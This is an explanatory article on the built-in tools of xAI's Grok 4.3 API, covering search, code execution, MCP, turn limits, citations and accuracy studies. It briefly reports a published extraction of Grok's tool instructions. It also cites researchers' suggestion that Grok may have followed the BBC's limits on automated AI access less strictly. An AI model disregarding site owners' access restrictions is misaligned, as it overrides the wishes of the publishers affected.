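# Built-in tools in the Grok 4.3 API

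## What Grok 4.3 is and which tools it can use

Grok 4.3 is a large language model from xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. xAI opened it to outside developers on 30 April 2026. On its own, a language model can only write text, working from its training data and whatever the user sends. If a developer allows it, Grok 4.3 can also search the web, search posts on the social network X, run Python programs, and look through files the developer has uploaded. xAI runs these functions on its own servers and calls them built-in tools.

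The company has had three names in 2026. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, announced on 2 February that it had bought xAI (O'Brien, 2026). The company began calling itself SpaceXAI on 6 July (Gizmodo, 2026). On 4 October Musk posted that he would change the name to SpaceXSI. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) linked the change to President Trump's push for the term "super intelligence". The company's documentation now uses the name SpaceXSI but still calls the product "the xAI API", and other firms' pages use xAI or SpaceXAI.

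### Requests, tokens and the context window

An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. To use Grok 4.3 in an app, a developer has the app send xAI's servers a request containing the model's name (`grok-4.3`), the user's question and any settings, and the servers return the answer. The built-in tools work through a request format called the Responses API. This format is compatible with OpenAI's, so a developer can use OpenAI's software library to send requests to xAI's address.

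Models read and write text in tokens, units about as long as a short word or part of a longer one, and xAI bills by the token. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, including the question, the earlier conversation, the tool results and the answer. xAI's model page, *Grok 4.3*, lists a window of 1,000,000 tokens, enough for several thick novels. That is twice the window of the newer Grok 4.6 and 4.7, though xAI charges a higher rate for requests above 200,000 tokens.

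The model accepts text and images and returns text. Images must be JPEG or PNG files of at most 20 MiB each, and xAI sets no limit on their number. Developers can also attach PDFs, whose contents count as input tokens. xAI lists only text and images as inputs, and Amazon, which also hosts the model, marks video as unsupported. Apidog (2026), a software vendor's blog, described video input as new in Grok 4.3, but this looks like a mistake.

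### Why the model needs tools

Grok 4.3's knowledge stops in December 2025, according to Oracle's *Use xAI Grok 4.3 in OCI Generative AI* (2026). If a user asks about last week's election, the model can't answer from its training data and may give an outdated or wrong answer. xAI tells developers that Grok has no knowledge of events after its training data, and that they should turn on web search or X search if they need current information.

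Besides recent news, the model has to look up a company's contracts and internal manuals, which were probably never in its training data. Arithmetic over thousands of rows is more reliable when a program does it than when the model writes out the answer token by token.

The model accesses all of this through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with given arguments, for example `web_search` with the query "Chicago weather tonight". The model only writes the request, and another program carries it out. That program runs on xAI's servers if the tool is built-in and belongs to the developer if the tool is client-side.

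Suppose an airline builds an assistant on Grok 4.3, and a passenger asks whether tonight's storm in Chicago will affect booking K7Q2. The model calls `web_search` to check the weather. xAI's servers run the search and pass the results to the model without involving the airline's program. The model also calls `get_booking`, a function the airline defined, with the argument `K7Q2`. xAI cannot run that function because it has no access to the airline's database, so the API returns the tool call to the airline's program, which looks up the booking and sends the details back. The model can then write its answer.

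xAI's *Tools Overview* uses the term "function calling" for client-side tools. They take more work, since the developer has to write and run the code, but they leave the developer in full control of what happens. Built-in tools need only a line or two of configuration. In exchange, xAI decides how the search or the code runs, and it charges for tool use on top of the tokens.

### The tools

A developer enables a built-in tool by naming it in the request, and the model decides whether to use it. At launch, VentureBeat's *xAI launches Grok 4.3 at an aggressively low price* (2026) listed web search, X search, code execution, and search over collections and attached files. xAI's changelog, *Release Notes*, shows when each tool reached the API. It also lists remote MCP tools, which xAI announced for the API as a whole rather than for a particular model.

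| Tool | What it does | In the API since |
|---|---|---|
| Web search (`web_search`) | Searches the internet and opens web pages | 15 October 2025 |
| X search (`x_search`) | Searches posts, user profiles and threads on X | 15 October 2025 |
| Code execution (`code_execution`) | Runs Python code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment | 15 October 2025 |
| Collections search | Searches a collection, meaning a group of uploaded files with an index | 7 November 2025 |
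| File attachments | Searches files attached to a conversation | 7 November 2025 |
| Remote MCP tools | Connects the model to tools on other servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard | 7 November 2025 |

xAI sometimes calls code execution "Code Interpreter", but the two names refer to the same tool.

xAI now lists image generation as a built-in tool too. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs*, a log of changes to the company's documentation, recorded the new page on 4 August 2026, three months after Grok 4.3 came out. xAI's overview of the tools does not specify which models can use it, and the sample code there names Grok 4.7. A developer should test image generation with Grok 4.3 before relying on it.

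Launch coverage also described Grok 4.3 producing finished spreadsheets, PDFs and slide decks, but xAI's list of built-in API tools doesn't include a document tool.

### Release history

Earlier models such as Grok 4.1 Fast were already using the built-in tools when Grok 4.3 arrived. On 20 May 2025 xAI added Live Search to the API, which let developers request answers that drew on supported data sources. The present tools became generally available on 15 October 2025. xAI described them as "agentic", meaning that the model chooses which tools to call and when. On 7 November xAI added the file tools and remote MCP, and let developers mix built-in and client-side tools in one conversation.

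Grok 4.3 directly succeeded Grok 4.20, which xAI released on 10 March 2026. Oracle describes Grok 4.3 as a model of the same scale with an improved architecture. In April, xAI ran a beta test in its apps for subscribers to SuperGrok or X's equivalent, Premium+. Apidog dates the start to 17 April.

Sources disagree about the date of the API release. OpenRouter and Vercel, which both run services that pass requests on to many companies' models, give 30 April in OpenRouter's launch listing, *xAI* (2026), and Vercel's page *Grok 4.3*. Oracle's notice is dated 1 May, and Apidog adds that "full general availability" came on 6 May. xAI's changelog has no entry for Grok 4.3. Its 30 April entry is about cost tracking, and its 1 May entry is about voice cloning.

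The best-supported release date is 30 April. VentureBeat's article of 1 May reported that xAI had shipped the model "last night", which fits the two listings. The May dates seem to refer to later events, such as Oracle's own launch and xAI's wider announcement. Even Apidog, the source for 6 May, says API access began on 30 April.

Two weeks later, on 15 May, xAI retired a group of older models and began sending most of their text requests to Grok 4.3. According to xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, requests for `grok-3`, for example, go to Grok 4.3 and are billed at its prices.

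xAI has since released Grok 4.5 (8 July), Grok 4.6 (12 August) and Grok 4.7 (21 September).

### Reasoning settings

Grok 4.3 is a reasoning model: it can work through a problem in intermediate text before it answers. It also uses this text to plan its tool use. xAI bills these reasoning tokens at the same rate as the answer. Developers see a summary instead of the full reasoning. xAI can also return the reasoning in encrypted form, which developers can send back with the next request so that the model can continue its reasoning.

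Early descriptions of the model got one thing wrong, or at least it did not stay true for long. OpenRouter's launch listing stated that reasoning was always active, with no way to turn it off or adjust it. VentureBeat called it a "permanent state" and saw it as a break with earlier models. But xAI's *Reasoning*, a developer guide from the period when Grok 4.3 was the main model, describes a setting called `reasoning_effort` with four levels:

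- `none` turns reasoning off, for simple requests that need a near-instant answer.
- `low` is the default, and xAI recommends it for general agentic work and tool calling.
- `medium` suits complex data analysis and long documents.
- `high` is for very hard problems, such as competition mathematics.

The guide correctly describes the current API. Under xAI's retirement plan, requests for its old non-reasoning models went to Grok 4.3 from 15 May with reasoning switched off, using the `none` level. OpenRouter's *Grok 4.3*, a later version of the listing, gives the same four levels. It also includes test results from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, in which the model scored 65.8% on a set of difficult science questions without reasoning and 90.1% at `high`. This large gap suggests that the setting does change how the model works.

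The changelog does not show whether xAI added the setting in the first two weeks of May or whether the launch descriptions from OpenRouter and VentureBeat were wrong from the start.

The phrase "always-on" still appears in places. AWS's *Grok 4.3*, the model's page on Amazon's cloud platform, uses it in the same sentence that lists `none` as an option. The page later explains that reasoning is on by default and that `none` disables it, so "always-on" is sensibly read as "on by default".

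The November 2026 version of *Reasoning*, part of xAI's current documentation, covers Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 and no longer mentions Grok 4.3. Those newer models default to `high` reasoning effort, and developers cannot turn their reasoning off. Neither rule applies to Grok 4.3. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also states in the documentation for its testing software that Grok 4.3 accepts the effort setting and that only the three later models have reasoning that cannot be disabled.

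A developer who moves an app that uses tools from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.7 without changing the settings goes from a default of `low` to `high`, and will probably see slower answers and be billed for more reasoning tokens.

### Availability in December 2026

Grok 4.3 is no longer xAI's recommended model. By August the company was recommending Grok 4.6 for code and general text work, and it has since released Grok 4.7. But xAI still serves Grok 4.3, with listed limits of 37 requests per second and 10 million tokens per minute. The company's changelog, last updated on 13 November, lists no retirement date for Grok 4.3.

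Under xAI's general naming rules, a plain model name such as `grok-4.3` points to the latest stable version of that model, so the version behind it may change. A name ending in `-latest` points to the newest version. Only a name ending in a date always points to the same version, so a developer who needs consistent behaviour should use a dated name if xAI offers one.

Several cloud platforms also host the model. Oracle has offered it since 1 May. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.3* lists it as a preview from 27 May, with a context length of 200,000 tokens, a fifth of what xAI allows. Amazon added it to Bedrock, its service for running AI models, on 15 June and has committed to keeping it there until at least 15 June 2027.

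## How one request turns into a series of tool calls

A developer sends one request and gets one answer, but in between Grok 4.3 may search, open pages and run programs many times. xAI's servers run this process as a loop. xAI's *Overview* lists five steps:

1. The model analyses the question and works out what information or actions it needs.
2. It decides whether to call a tool or give a final answer.
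3. If it calls a built-in tool, xAI's servers run the tool. If it calls a client-side tool, the API returns the call to the developer's program.
4. The model processes the result and repeats the cycle until it has enough information.
5. The API returns the final answer, with citations where they apply.

Each time the model continues, xAI's servers put the whole conversation in its context window, including its earlier tool calls and their results. The model can therefore use what it has just found to choose its next query. The conversation grows with every step, which is why long research runs use so many input tokens.

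In a sample run in xAI's documentation, the model looked for production figures in a collection of Tesla's financial filings. It searched for "Tesla Q4 2024 vehicle production" after 1,240 reasoning tokens, and for "Tesla vehicle production nine months 2024" after a total of 2,804. Together the two figures cover the full year. The model started its answer at 3,352 tokens.

Because the choice to use a tool is the model's, a developer who enables web search may still get an answer that comes only from training data. The `tool_choice` setting changes this. xAI's *Function Calling* gives four options:

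- `auto`, the default, leaves the decision to the model.
- `required` makes the model call at least one tool.
- `none` turns tool calling off.
- Naming a particular function forces the model to call it.

Sources differ on how many tools a developer can offer in one request. xAI's function-calling guide, last updated on 23 November 2026, sets the limit at 1,000. xAI's *Responses*, the technical reference for the request format, gives 128, as did InfoQ's *xAI Releases Grok Skills and Updates Tool Calling Responses API* in May. The higher number is probably current. The reference also states that only functions and web search work as tools, which is clearly out of date.

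All of this requires the Responses API or xAI's Python library, the xAI SDK, which reaches the same tools over a different connection. An older request format, Chat Completions, still exists, but xAI has deprecated it. According to xAI's *Comparison with Chat Completions API*, Chat Completions supports only client-side functions.

### Turns and the `max_turns` limit

xAI's *Tool Usage Details* defines a turn as one round of the loop. In each turn the model analyses the current context and decides to call one or more tools, the tools run and return their results, and the model processes those results. A tool call is one use of one tool, so a single turn can contain several calls.

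Suppose a user asks which of London, Paris and Rome will be warmest tomorrow. The model might search for all three forecasts at once, then open another page to check the Rome forecast because it is old. That makes four tool calls in two turns. The three searches can share a turn because none depends on another's result. The check on Rome has to wait for the next turn because it depends on the result of the Rome search.

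Parallel calls are on by default, and a developer can switch them off by setting `parallel_tool_calls` to false.

To limit the length of the loop, a developer sets `max_turns`. The setting doesn't directly limit the number of calls. With `max_turns` at 1, the model could still run several searches side by side. xAI suggests these values:

| Type of request | Suggested `max_turns` | What to expect |
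|---|---|---|
| Quick lookup | 1–2 | Fastest answer, but it may miss deeper information |
| Balanced research | 3–5 | A compromise between speed and thoroughness |
| Deep research | 10 or more, or no setting | The fullest answer, with a longer wait and a higher cost |

If a developer leaves out `max_turns`, xAI's servers apply a default cap to the loop. xAI doesn't give the cap's value, so a developer who needs predictable behaviour should set `max_turns` explicitly.

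When the model reaches the limit, it stops calling tools and answers from the information it has gathered, rather than returning an error, even if the research is unfinished. In describing the limit, xAI doesn't mention any warning that such an answer may be incomplete. A developer who sets a low limit could prompt the model to state what it couldn't check.

A separate setting, `max_output_tokens`, limits how much text the model generates, including its reasoning. The default is 128,000 tokens.

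### What the developer can see

xAI's *Streaming & Synchronous Requests* describes two ways to receive an answer. In streaming mode, the API sends information as the work goes on, so the developer's program can show each tool call, its arguments and a running count of reasoning tokens. In synchronous mode, the program waits until the whole loop has finished and then receives everything at once. xAI strongly recommends streaming for requests that use tools, since a long run otherwise leaves the user looking at a blank screen.

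xAI marks the `background` setting in OpenAI's format as unsupported, so a program normally has to keep its connection open while a long job runs. Some of xAI's sample code raises the timeout to one hour for reasoning models.

One built-in tool can appear under several names in the list of calls. If a developer enables `web_search`, for example, the xAI SDK may report calls to `web_search`, `browse_page` or `open_page_with_find`. These are separate functions within the same tool, and the developer can see from the name whether the model was searching or reading a page.

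The Responses API uses broader labels, reporting a web search as `web_search_call` and code execution as `code_interpreter_call`. An X search appears as `custom_tool_call`, with an identifier that starts with `xs_`. An older code sample from xAI looks for `x_search_call` instead, so a program based on it could miss X searches in its logs.

The developer sees the model's tool calls but, by default, not what the tools returned. If the model searches for "Chicago weather tonight", the program receives that query and later the answer, but not the search results the model read in between.

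xAI's documentation contradicts itself on whether a developer can get those results. The page on tool usage states flatly that the API does not return them. The page on streaming explains that xAI leaves them out by default "since they can be large", and that developers can ask for them through a setting called `include`. xAI last updated both pages on 10 October 2026. The streaming page is more convincing because it gives the exact value to use for each tool:

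| Tool | Value in the xAI SDK | Value in the Responses API |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | `web_search_call_output` | `web_search_call.action.sources` |
| X search | `x_search_call_output` | None listed |
| Code execution | `code_execution_call_output` | `code_interpreter_call.outputs` |
| Collections search | `collections_search_call_output` | `file_search_call.results` |
| File attachments | `attachment_search_call_output` | None listed |
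| Remote MCP tools | `mcp_call_output` | Not needed, as the API always returns the output |

The Responses API value for web search seems, from its name, to return the sources rather than the text the model read. A developer who wants to inspect the full results may be better off with the xAI SDK.

The Responses API may also be able to return X search results. Pydantic, which makes a Python library for building AI agents, gives the value `x_search_call.outputs` for this. But its value for collections search also differs from xAI's, so developers should test both values before relying on them.

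### When a tool call fails

A tool call can fail because a web page doesn't exist, someone deleted an X post, the model wrote the arguments incorrectly, or a service is temporarily down. xAI says the model then tries another approach if needed. If a news article won't open, it might search for another report of the same event. xAI doesn't publish figures on how often this works.

The developer's program doesn't have to handle a failed built-in call. But the failed attempt presumably uses up a turn, so a low `max_turns` leaves the model fewer chances to recover.

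The xAI SDK keeps two records that help a developer spot failed tool calls. The `tool_calls` list contains every call the model attempted. The `server_side_tool_usage` record counts only the calls that returned a meaningful response. xAI charges only for successful calls.

If `tool_calls` shows six web calls and the usage record shows five, one of them failed. You can't tell which one from the usage record, because it groups calls by tool and counts both searches and page visits as web search. In the Responses API, the usage part of the response has similar counters, such as `web_search_calls` and `code_interpreter_calls`.

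A tool call can succeed without being useful. For example, a search can return a page unrelated to the question, and xAI would presumably still count the call as successful.

### Source lists and citations

xAI's *Citations* describes two kinds of source information that come with answers based on searches. The first is a list of URLs for all the sources the model came across. The API always returns this list, which it builds from the successful tool calls. The list includes pages the model looked at and then judged irrelevant, so a long list doesn't mean the model used many sources in its answer.

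The other kind is the inline citation, a numbered link that the model places in the text of its answer. Numbers start at 1, and the model reuses a number if it cites the same source again. The default depends on how the developer connects:

| | Responses API | xAI SDK |
|---|---|---|
| Default | On | Off |
| Value of `include` that changes it | `no_inline_citations` | `inline_citations` |

When inline citations are on, the model determines when and where to cite, and it may write an answer without any links. For each link, the API returns the source's address and the link's exact position in the text. An app can use these positions to replace the links with footnotes or buttons.

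Each address in the full source list was found by a successful tool call. The model may not have read the page closely, since it may have seen only a short extract in the search results. An inline link also doesn't prove that the page supports the sentence next to it. The model writes the sentence and chooses the link, and xAI doesn't describe any step that checks one against the other. A page that does support the sentence can still be wrong.

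A sample answer by Grok 4.7 in xAI's documentation shows that links can be only loosely matched to claims. The answer, which is about xAI itself, has one Wikipedia link after three sentences about SpaceX's purchase of the company, its relationship with X, and its expansion into data centres. A reader can't tell whether the link is meant to support all three. The next paragraph gives the location of the company's headquarters without a link.

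A person needs to check any important claim against the cited page. Software can help by checking that each inline link also appears in the full source list.

### Combining built-in tools with a developer's own function

xAI's *Advanced Usage* includes a worked example that combines web search with a developer's weather function. The user asks for the weather in the home city of the team that won the 2025 NBA championship. The model needs to find the team before it can look up the weather, so it can't make both calls in parallel.

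The developer gives the model two tools, the built-in `web_search` and a client-side function called `get_weather`. For `get_weather`, the request contains only a description: the function's name, what it does, and the fact that it needs a city. The code stays on the developer's computer. The example then runs as follows:

1. The program sends the question and the two tool definitions to xAI.
2. The model calls `web_search` with the query "Who won the 2025 NBA championship?" and asks for five results. xAI's servers run the search.
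3. The model learns that the Oklahoma City Thunder won. It calls `get_weather` with "Oklahoma City" as the city.
4. xAI can't run that function, so the loop pauses. The first request ends, and the API returns the call to the developer's program.
5. The program runs `get_weather` and gets the text "The weather in Oklahoma City is sunny."
6. The program sends this result to xAI in a second request.
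7. The model answers that the Thunder won the championship and that the current weather in Oklahoma City is sunny.

In this example, xAI wrote `get_weather` as a stand-in that returns "sunny" for any city. The model can't detect that the result is made up, so it presents it as the current weather. A client-side function has to return accurate data, because the model may repeat whatever it receives.

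xAI wrote the example for Grok 4.1 Fast, but InfoQ describes the same division of work for Grok 4.3.

#### Why the turn count restarts

`max_turns` applies to each request separately. When the model calls a client-side function, the current request ends, and the program sends the result in a new request with a fresh count. In xAI's example, `max_turns` is 5 and the model makes three built-in tool calls before it calls a client-side function. After the program returns the result, the model can take up to five more turns with built-in tools, rather than the two that remained.

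A task that pauses several times can therefore take many more turns than the `max_turns` value. If `max_turns` is 5 and the task pauses twice, the model could take up to 15 turns across the three requests.

The setting also doesn't limit how often the model can call client-side functions. A developer who wants an overall limit has to count those calls in the program itself. Some libraries can do the counting. In one of xAI's examples, which uses a software kit from Vercel, the program stops after five steps.

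#### What the developer's program must handle

A program that uses both built-in and client-side tools must run only the client-side calls, because xAI has already run the others. In the xAI SDK, `tool_calls` lists both, so a program that doesn't check the type of each call might look for a local function called `web_search` and crash. xAI's helper `get_tool_call_type` identifies the client-side calls. In the Responses API, they are labeled `function_call`.

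The model may return several client-side function calls at once, such as weather lookups for three cities. The program should run all of them before it continues. xAI's sample code collects the results, attaches the matching call's identifier to each, and sends them back together.

If the model calls a function that doesn't exist, the sample code returns a short error message as the result so that the model can correct itself.

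Besides allowing access to private data, the pause lets the developer inspect a request before anything happens. For example, an airline's program could let the model look up a booking freely but ask the passenger to confirm before running a function that cancels the flight.

### Remote MCP tools

A developer can connect Grok 4.3 to tools on another company's server through MCP by giving xAI the server's address, a label for it and, if necessary, an access token. xAI then manages the connection and calls the tools for the model.

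In a Grok 4.3 example from xAI's *Remote MCP Tools*, the developer connects the model to DeepWiki's MCP server and asks what the xAI SDK can do. The model can call DeepWiki's tools to find out, without the developer having to write any functions. A request can include several MCP servers.

By default, the model gets access to every tool on the server. All the tool descriptions go into the context window, where they take up space and give the model more to consider. Developers can use the `allowed_tools` setting to list only the tools they need, which xAI also recommends for safety. For example, a developer might allow tools that read a database and leave out those that change it.

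Unlike client-side calls, MCP calls don't pause the loop. OpenAI's format has a `require_approval` setting for MCP tools, but xAI doesn't support it, so once a developer has allowed an MCP tool, the model can use it without further permission. A client-side function is safer for actions that a person should approve first.

### Carrying tool results into a later request

After the basketball answer, a user might follow up by asking who the team's best player was. If the program sends back only the visible conversation, the model has its earlier answer but not the search results it used, so it may need to search again. xAI offers two ways to keep the full record, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results.

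#### Storing the conversation on xAI's servers

The Responses API stores each response by default and gives it an identifier. To continue the conversation, the program sends the new question with this identifier in the `previous_response_id` field. xAI's servers restore the earlier conversation, so the program doesn't have to send it again. In the xAI SDK, developers turn storage on with `store_messages`.

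The follow-up request can use different tools and settings. A developer could use web search for the first question and code execution for the second, and the model would still have the search results. But according to xAI's technical reference, the earlier system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) still applies, and a developer can't supply new text in the `instructions` field together with `previous_response_id`.

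xAI keeps stored responses for 30 days, as xAI's *Generate Text* explains. Developers can delete a response sooner, or set `store` to false so that xAI doesn't save it for later use.

#### Keeping encrypted content

Alternatively, the developer can keep the record. xAI can encrypt the tool results and the model's reasoning and return them to the developer's program, which sends both back with the next request. The developer can't read them, but xAI's servers can decrypt them and give them to the model.

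This method suits customers with zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their requests and answers. It also works for conversations that need to continue after 30 days. However, the program must also save the encrypted content and include it each time.

With Grok 4.3, developers have to ask for encrypted content by setting `use_encrypted_content` to true in the xAI SDK or adding `reasoning.encrypted_content` to the `include` setting in the Responses API. Grok 4.7 always returns its encrypted reasoning in the Responses API, so code written for it may not work the same way with Grok 4.3.

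The earlier text isn't free with either method, because the model still has to read it again. It also still takes up space in the context window.

### Context compaction

A long conversation can fill up with old search results and page text. Context compaction shortens it. The developer sends the conversation to a separate xAI endpoint, which returns a single encrypted item to use in its place. According to xAI's *Context Compaction*, this item keeps the system prompts, attached files, earlier reasoning and a shortened record of the conversation, but leaves out lengthy tool results.

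In xAI's sample response, compaction reduces a conversation of 45 messages and 12,000 tokens to a record of about 800 tokens. These numbers illustrate the format and are not test results. xAI also claims that compaction gives sharper answers because old material no longer distracts the model, but its guide includes no measurements to support this.

Compaction loses some detail. If a user asks for the exact wording of a page the model read an hour ago, the model may have to open that page again. The compaction request also uses tokens, so compaction makes sense only for conversations that will continue for some time.

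Compaction doesn't work on a conversation that has already outgrown the context window, because the model has to read the whole text to shorten it. Developers also have to start compaction themselves. The Responses API accepts a `context_management` setting meant to handle compaction within an ordinary request, but according to xAI's technical reference, the servers don't yet act on it.

xAI's changelog dates compaction to 29 May 2026. The current guide uses Grok 4.7 in its examples. An earlier version from xAI used Grok 4.3, so the feature is not limited to the newer models.

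### WebSocket mode

Normally, the developer's program sends each request over the internet separately. In WebSocket mode, it keeps one connection open. After the first answer, the program sends only new material, such as the result of a client-side function, while xAI's servers keep the latest state of the conversation in memory. xAI added this mode on the same day as compaction. The examples in xAI's *WebSocket Mode* use Grok 4.3.

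The mode helps most when a task involves many client-side calls. A coding assistant, for example, may need to read a file on the developer's computer, change it, run a test and read the result, and each step requires a new request. The mode helps less with built-in tools, because xAI's servers can make many calls within a single request.

xAI reports that WebSocket mode reduced the total time by up to about 20% in its internal tests on tasks with many tool calls. The comparison was with separate requests that used `previous_response_id`. Since this is the best result xAI measured, other apps may see a smaller improvement.

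Because the conversation can stay in memory, the mode works with zero data retention and when `store` is false. But the server keeps only the most recent response on each connection, and it discards it if the next request fails. Each connection handles one request at a time and closes after 25 minutes. If xAI has stored the conversation, the program can reconnect and use the response's identifier to continue. Otherwise it has to send the full conversation again.

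## Searching and reading the web

Enabling the `web_search` tool lets the model search for web pages that match a query and open pages to read them. If a user asks when a museum closes tonight, the model might search for the museum, see opening hours in an extract from a travel site, and then open the museum's own page to check them.

xAI's *Web Search*, the company's guide to the tool, uses Grok 4.7 in all its examples, but the tool works with Grok 4.3 as well.

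### The functions inside the tool

xAI names five functions that count as web search and a sixth for images, but it doesn't explain how they differ. Two documents from July 2025, when Grok 4 was new, fill part of the gap. A programmer who posts on GitHub as simonw (2025) asked Grok's app for the full instructions for its search tool and published the reply. The other document, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), is an unofficial copy of Grok 4's instructions.

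| Function | What it appears to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| `web_search` | Returns a list of results for a query, 10 by default and 30 at most | Both 2025 documents |
| `web_search_with_snippets` | Returns a long extract from each result, for checking a fact quickly | Both 2025 documents |
| `browse_page` | Fetches a page and has a language model summarise it or pull out what Grok asked for | The unofficial copy |
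| `open_page` | Opens a page and returns its text | A guess from the name |
| `open_page_with_find` | Opens a page and looks for a particular word or phrase | A guess from the name |
| `search_images` | Searches for pictures | xAI's usage categories |

The 2025 documents are weak evidence about today's API because a model's description of its own tools can be wrong, and the app's tools may differ from the API's. But the two descriptions closely agree, and they fit xAI's basketball example, in which the model's `web_search` call requested five results.

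If `browse_page` still works as described, Grok receives a summary of the page instead of the full text. The summary could leave out an important date or footnote. A developer who finds only `browse_page` calls in the log should therefore check any exact quotation in the answer.

### Domain filters

A developer can use `allowed_domains` to limit the model to searching and opening pages on certain websites, or `excluded_domains` to block certain websites. Each list holds up to five domains. A health app, for example, might allow only the World Health Organization and a few national health agencies.

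One request can't contain both lists. xAI doesn't give a reason, but an allowed list already excludes every other site, so a second list would rarely add anything. Anthropic's *Web search tool* has the same rule.

A developer may want to search most of a site but exclude its user forum, for example. xAI's guide doesn't explain how the filters treat subdomains such as `forum.example.com`. Glitch9's *Class XWebSearch*, the documentation for another company's software kit, tells developers to write excluded domains without a subdomain, which suggests that excluding a domain blocks the whole site.

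The filters affect only what the web search tool retrieves. The model can still add something it learned in training, so an allowed list doesn't guarantee that every claim in the answer comes from the listed sites.

Web search has no date filter, though xAI's *X Search* lists start and end dates for searches of X posts. According to LiteLLM's *Web Search*, a guide to a library that connects to many companies' models, OpenAI lets developers choose how much search material the model receives, but xAI does not.

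### Image understanding and image search

Two settings let the model work with pictures from the web:

| | Image understanding | Image search |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | `enable_image_understanding` | `enable_image_search` |
| What the model can do | Examine pictures on pages it visits | Look for pictures and put them in its answer |
| Example | Read a chart whose figures aren't in the page's text | Show photos of a rocket on its launch pad |
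| Function it uses | `view_image` | `search_images` |

If a request includes both web search and X search, turning on image understanding for web search also turns it on for X search. A developer who wants the model to examine images on websites but not in X posts would have to use separate requests.

With image search, the answer contains each picture's web address in Markdown, a simple text format, and the developer's app has to display the picture. In xAI's example, the picture stays on the website of *Astronomy* magazine, so it would disappear from the answer if the magazine removed it. The pictures are also added to the model's context while it writes the answer.

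xAI's changelog dates image search to 27 May 2026, four weeks after the release of Grok 4.3 and six weeks before Grok 4.5. Grok 4.3 therefore almost certainly supports it. Vercel's software kit doesn't offer the setting yet.

### When sources disagree

Search is harder when an answer has changed recently and the old one is still online. xAI's own tools provide two good test questions.

Suppose a user asks how many X accounts a developer can restrict an X search to. xAI gives a limit of 20, or 10 through Vercel's kit, while Nous Research's *X (Twitter) Search*, a guide for an AI agent that uses xAI's tool, gives 10. A domain filter that allows only xAI's documentation site works well here because the official page is right. The model won't see the Nous Research page and should find the limit of 20.

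xAI charged for X search by the call until 21 September 2026, when it began charging for each post and user profile fetched. xAI explains this on its page about tool usage, but the changelog doesn't mention the change. The changelog's last entry on tool prices, from November 2025, still gives a price per 1,000 successful calls.

A domain filter can't exclude the old rule and keep the new one, because both are on the same site. Anthropic's filter can target part of a site, such as `example.com/blog`, but xAI's guide describes no such option.

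xAI last updated the changelog, which contains the old rule, on 13 November and the usage page on 10 October. A model that prefers the more recently updated page would therefore choose the old rule. The model has to identify when each rule took effect.

Filters can also hide a correct answer. If a developer allows only a company's website and that site is out of date, the model can't read a newspaper article that reports the change. Five sites may be too few for a broad question. Filters are most useful when the developer already knows which sites to trust, and they can reduce the model's exposure to malicious pages.

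For questions like the one about charges, a developer can tell the model to open the relevant pages, give the date of each rule and report any disagreement between the pages. The model may still choose the wrong rule, but the user is more likely to notice.

### How often Grok finds the right answer

The independent tests of Grok's web search used earlier models, so they are only a rough guide to Grok 4.3. The most detailed is *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Over 14 days in February 2026, the study asked six AI models 2,100 questions based on that day's BBC News stories, each with five possible answers. The stories came from the BBC's services for the US and Canada, French-speaking Africa, and Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish readers. The study tested Grok 4, released in July 2025, through the API with web search on.

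Grok 4 answered 95.0% of the questions correctly. Only Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored higher, at 95.6%, but it also wrote the questions, so that gap means little. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 85.0%.

Grok answered about 97% of the US and Canada questions correctly with search and 51% without it, the largest drop of any model. Random guessing would have scored 20%.

The 95% figure is probably higher than an ordinary user would see. On one day in April, the researchers also asked questions without giving possible answers, and Grok 4's score fell by 13 percentage points. BBC stories are also easier to find than most local news.

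Grok 4 scored lower on the Hindi questions (86.0%) than on the other five sets (95.7% to 98.0%). All six models did worst in Hindi, often because they relied on English sources with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi story put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, while English shipping reports gave 10–12%. The researchers sent all their requests from the United States, which may have made English results more likely.

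Across all six models, 71.5% of the errors happened because the model found nothing useful or found a related page with different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the correct source. The choice of sources is therefore a better place for a developer to start than the reasoning setting.

#### Questions that contain a mistake

Users often get a detail wrong when they ask about the news. To test how models handle this, Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in each of 100 questions about US and Canadian stories. One question asked who was in a group of six avalanche survivors, but the BBC had described the nine victims. The models could answer that they had insufficient information.

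Grok 4 got 70% of these questions right, the best result among the four models tested, while GPT-5 got 19%. But Grok 4 noticed the false detail only 59% of the time, so users can't rely on it to correct their mistakes. The test covered four days and only English questions, and the researchers treat the results as suggestive.

### How well Grok cites its sources

CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that Grok 3, then in beta, answered 94% of questions incorrectly in an early test of eight AI search products in February 2025. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave each product 200 extracts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search for each extract returned the original article among the first three results. Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages, and Grok 2 often linked to a publisher's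 home page instead of the article.

The Tow Center tested consumer chatbots, not the API, and asked each question once. Its results are weak evidence about Grok 4.3, which is several versions newer. The API also builds its full source list from successful tool calls, which should make invented URLs rare there.

A year later, Suzgun and colleagues told the models to cite any sources they used, but about one in eight of Grok 4's answers still had no link. For Gemini 3 Flash, it was fewer than one in fifty.

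Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, more than any other model in the test. The BBC restricts automated access by AI companies, and the researchers suggest that Grok may have followed such limits less strictly. Its higher citation rate therefore may not mean that its search was better. Models that almost never cited the BBC still found many of the answers elsewhere.

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of the pages that 12 systems cited when answering 100 questions. It scored 3,996 sources for qualities such as relevance, accuracy and freshness. Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning off, came second with 83.4 out of 100, behind GPT-5 with 89.1. The researchers don't specify whether they used Grok's app or its API. One of them also works for Gensee, whose search tool came third.

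Grok's sources scored second lowest for freshness, ahead of only Google Search's. This would matter for questions like the one about X search charges, but the evidence is weak. A language model did the scoring, and it differed from human graders more on freshness than on any other measure, by an average of 0.91 points on a five-point scale.

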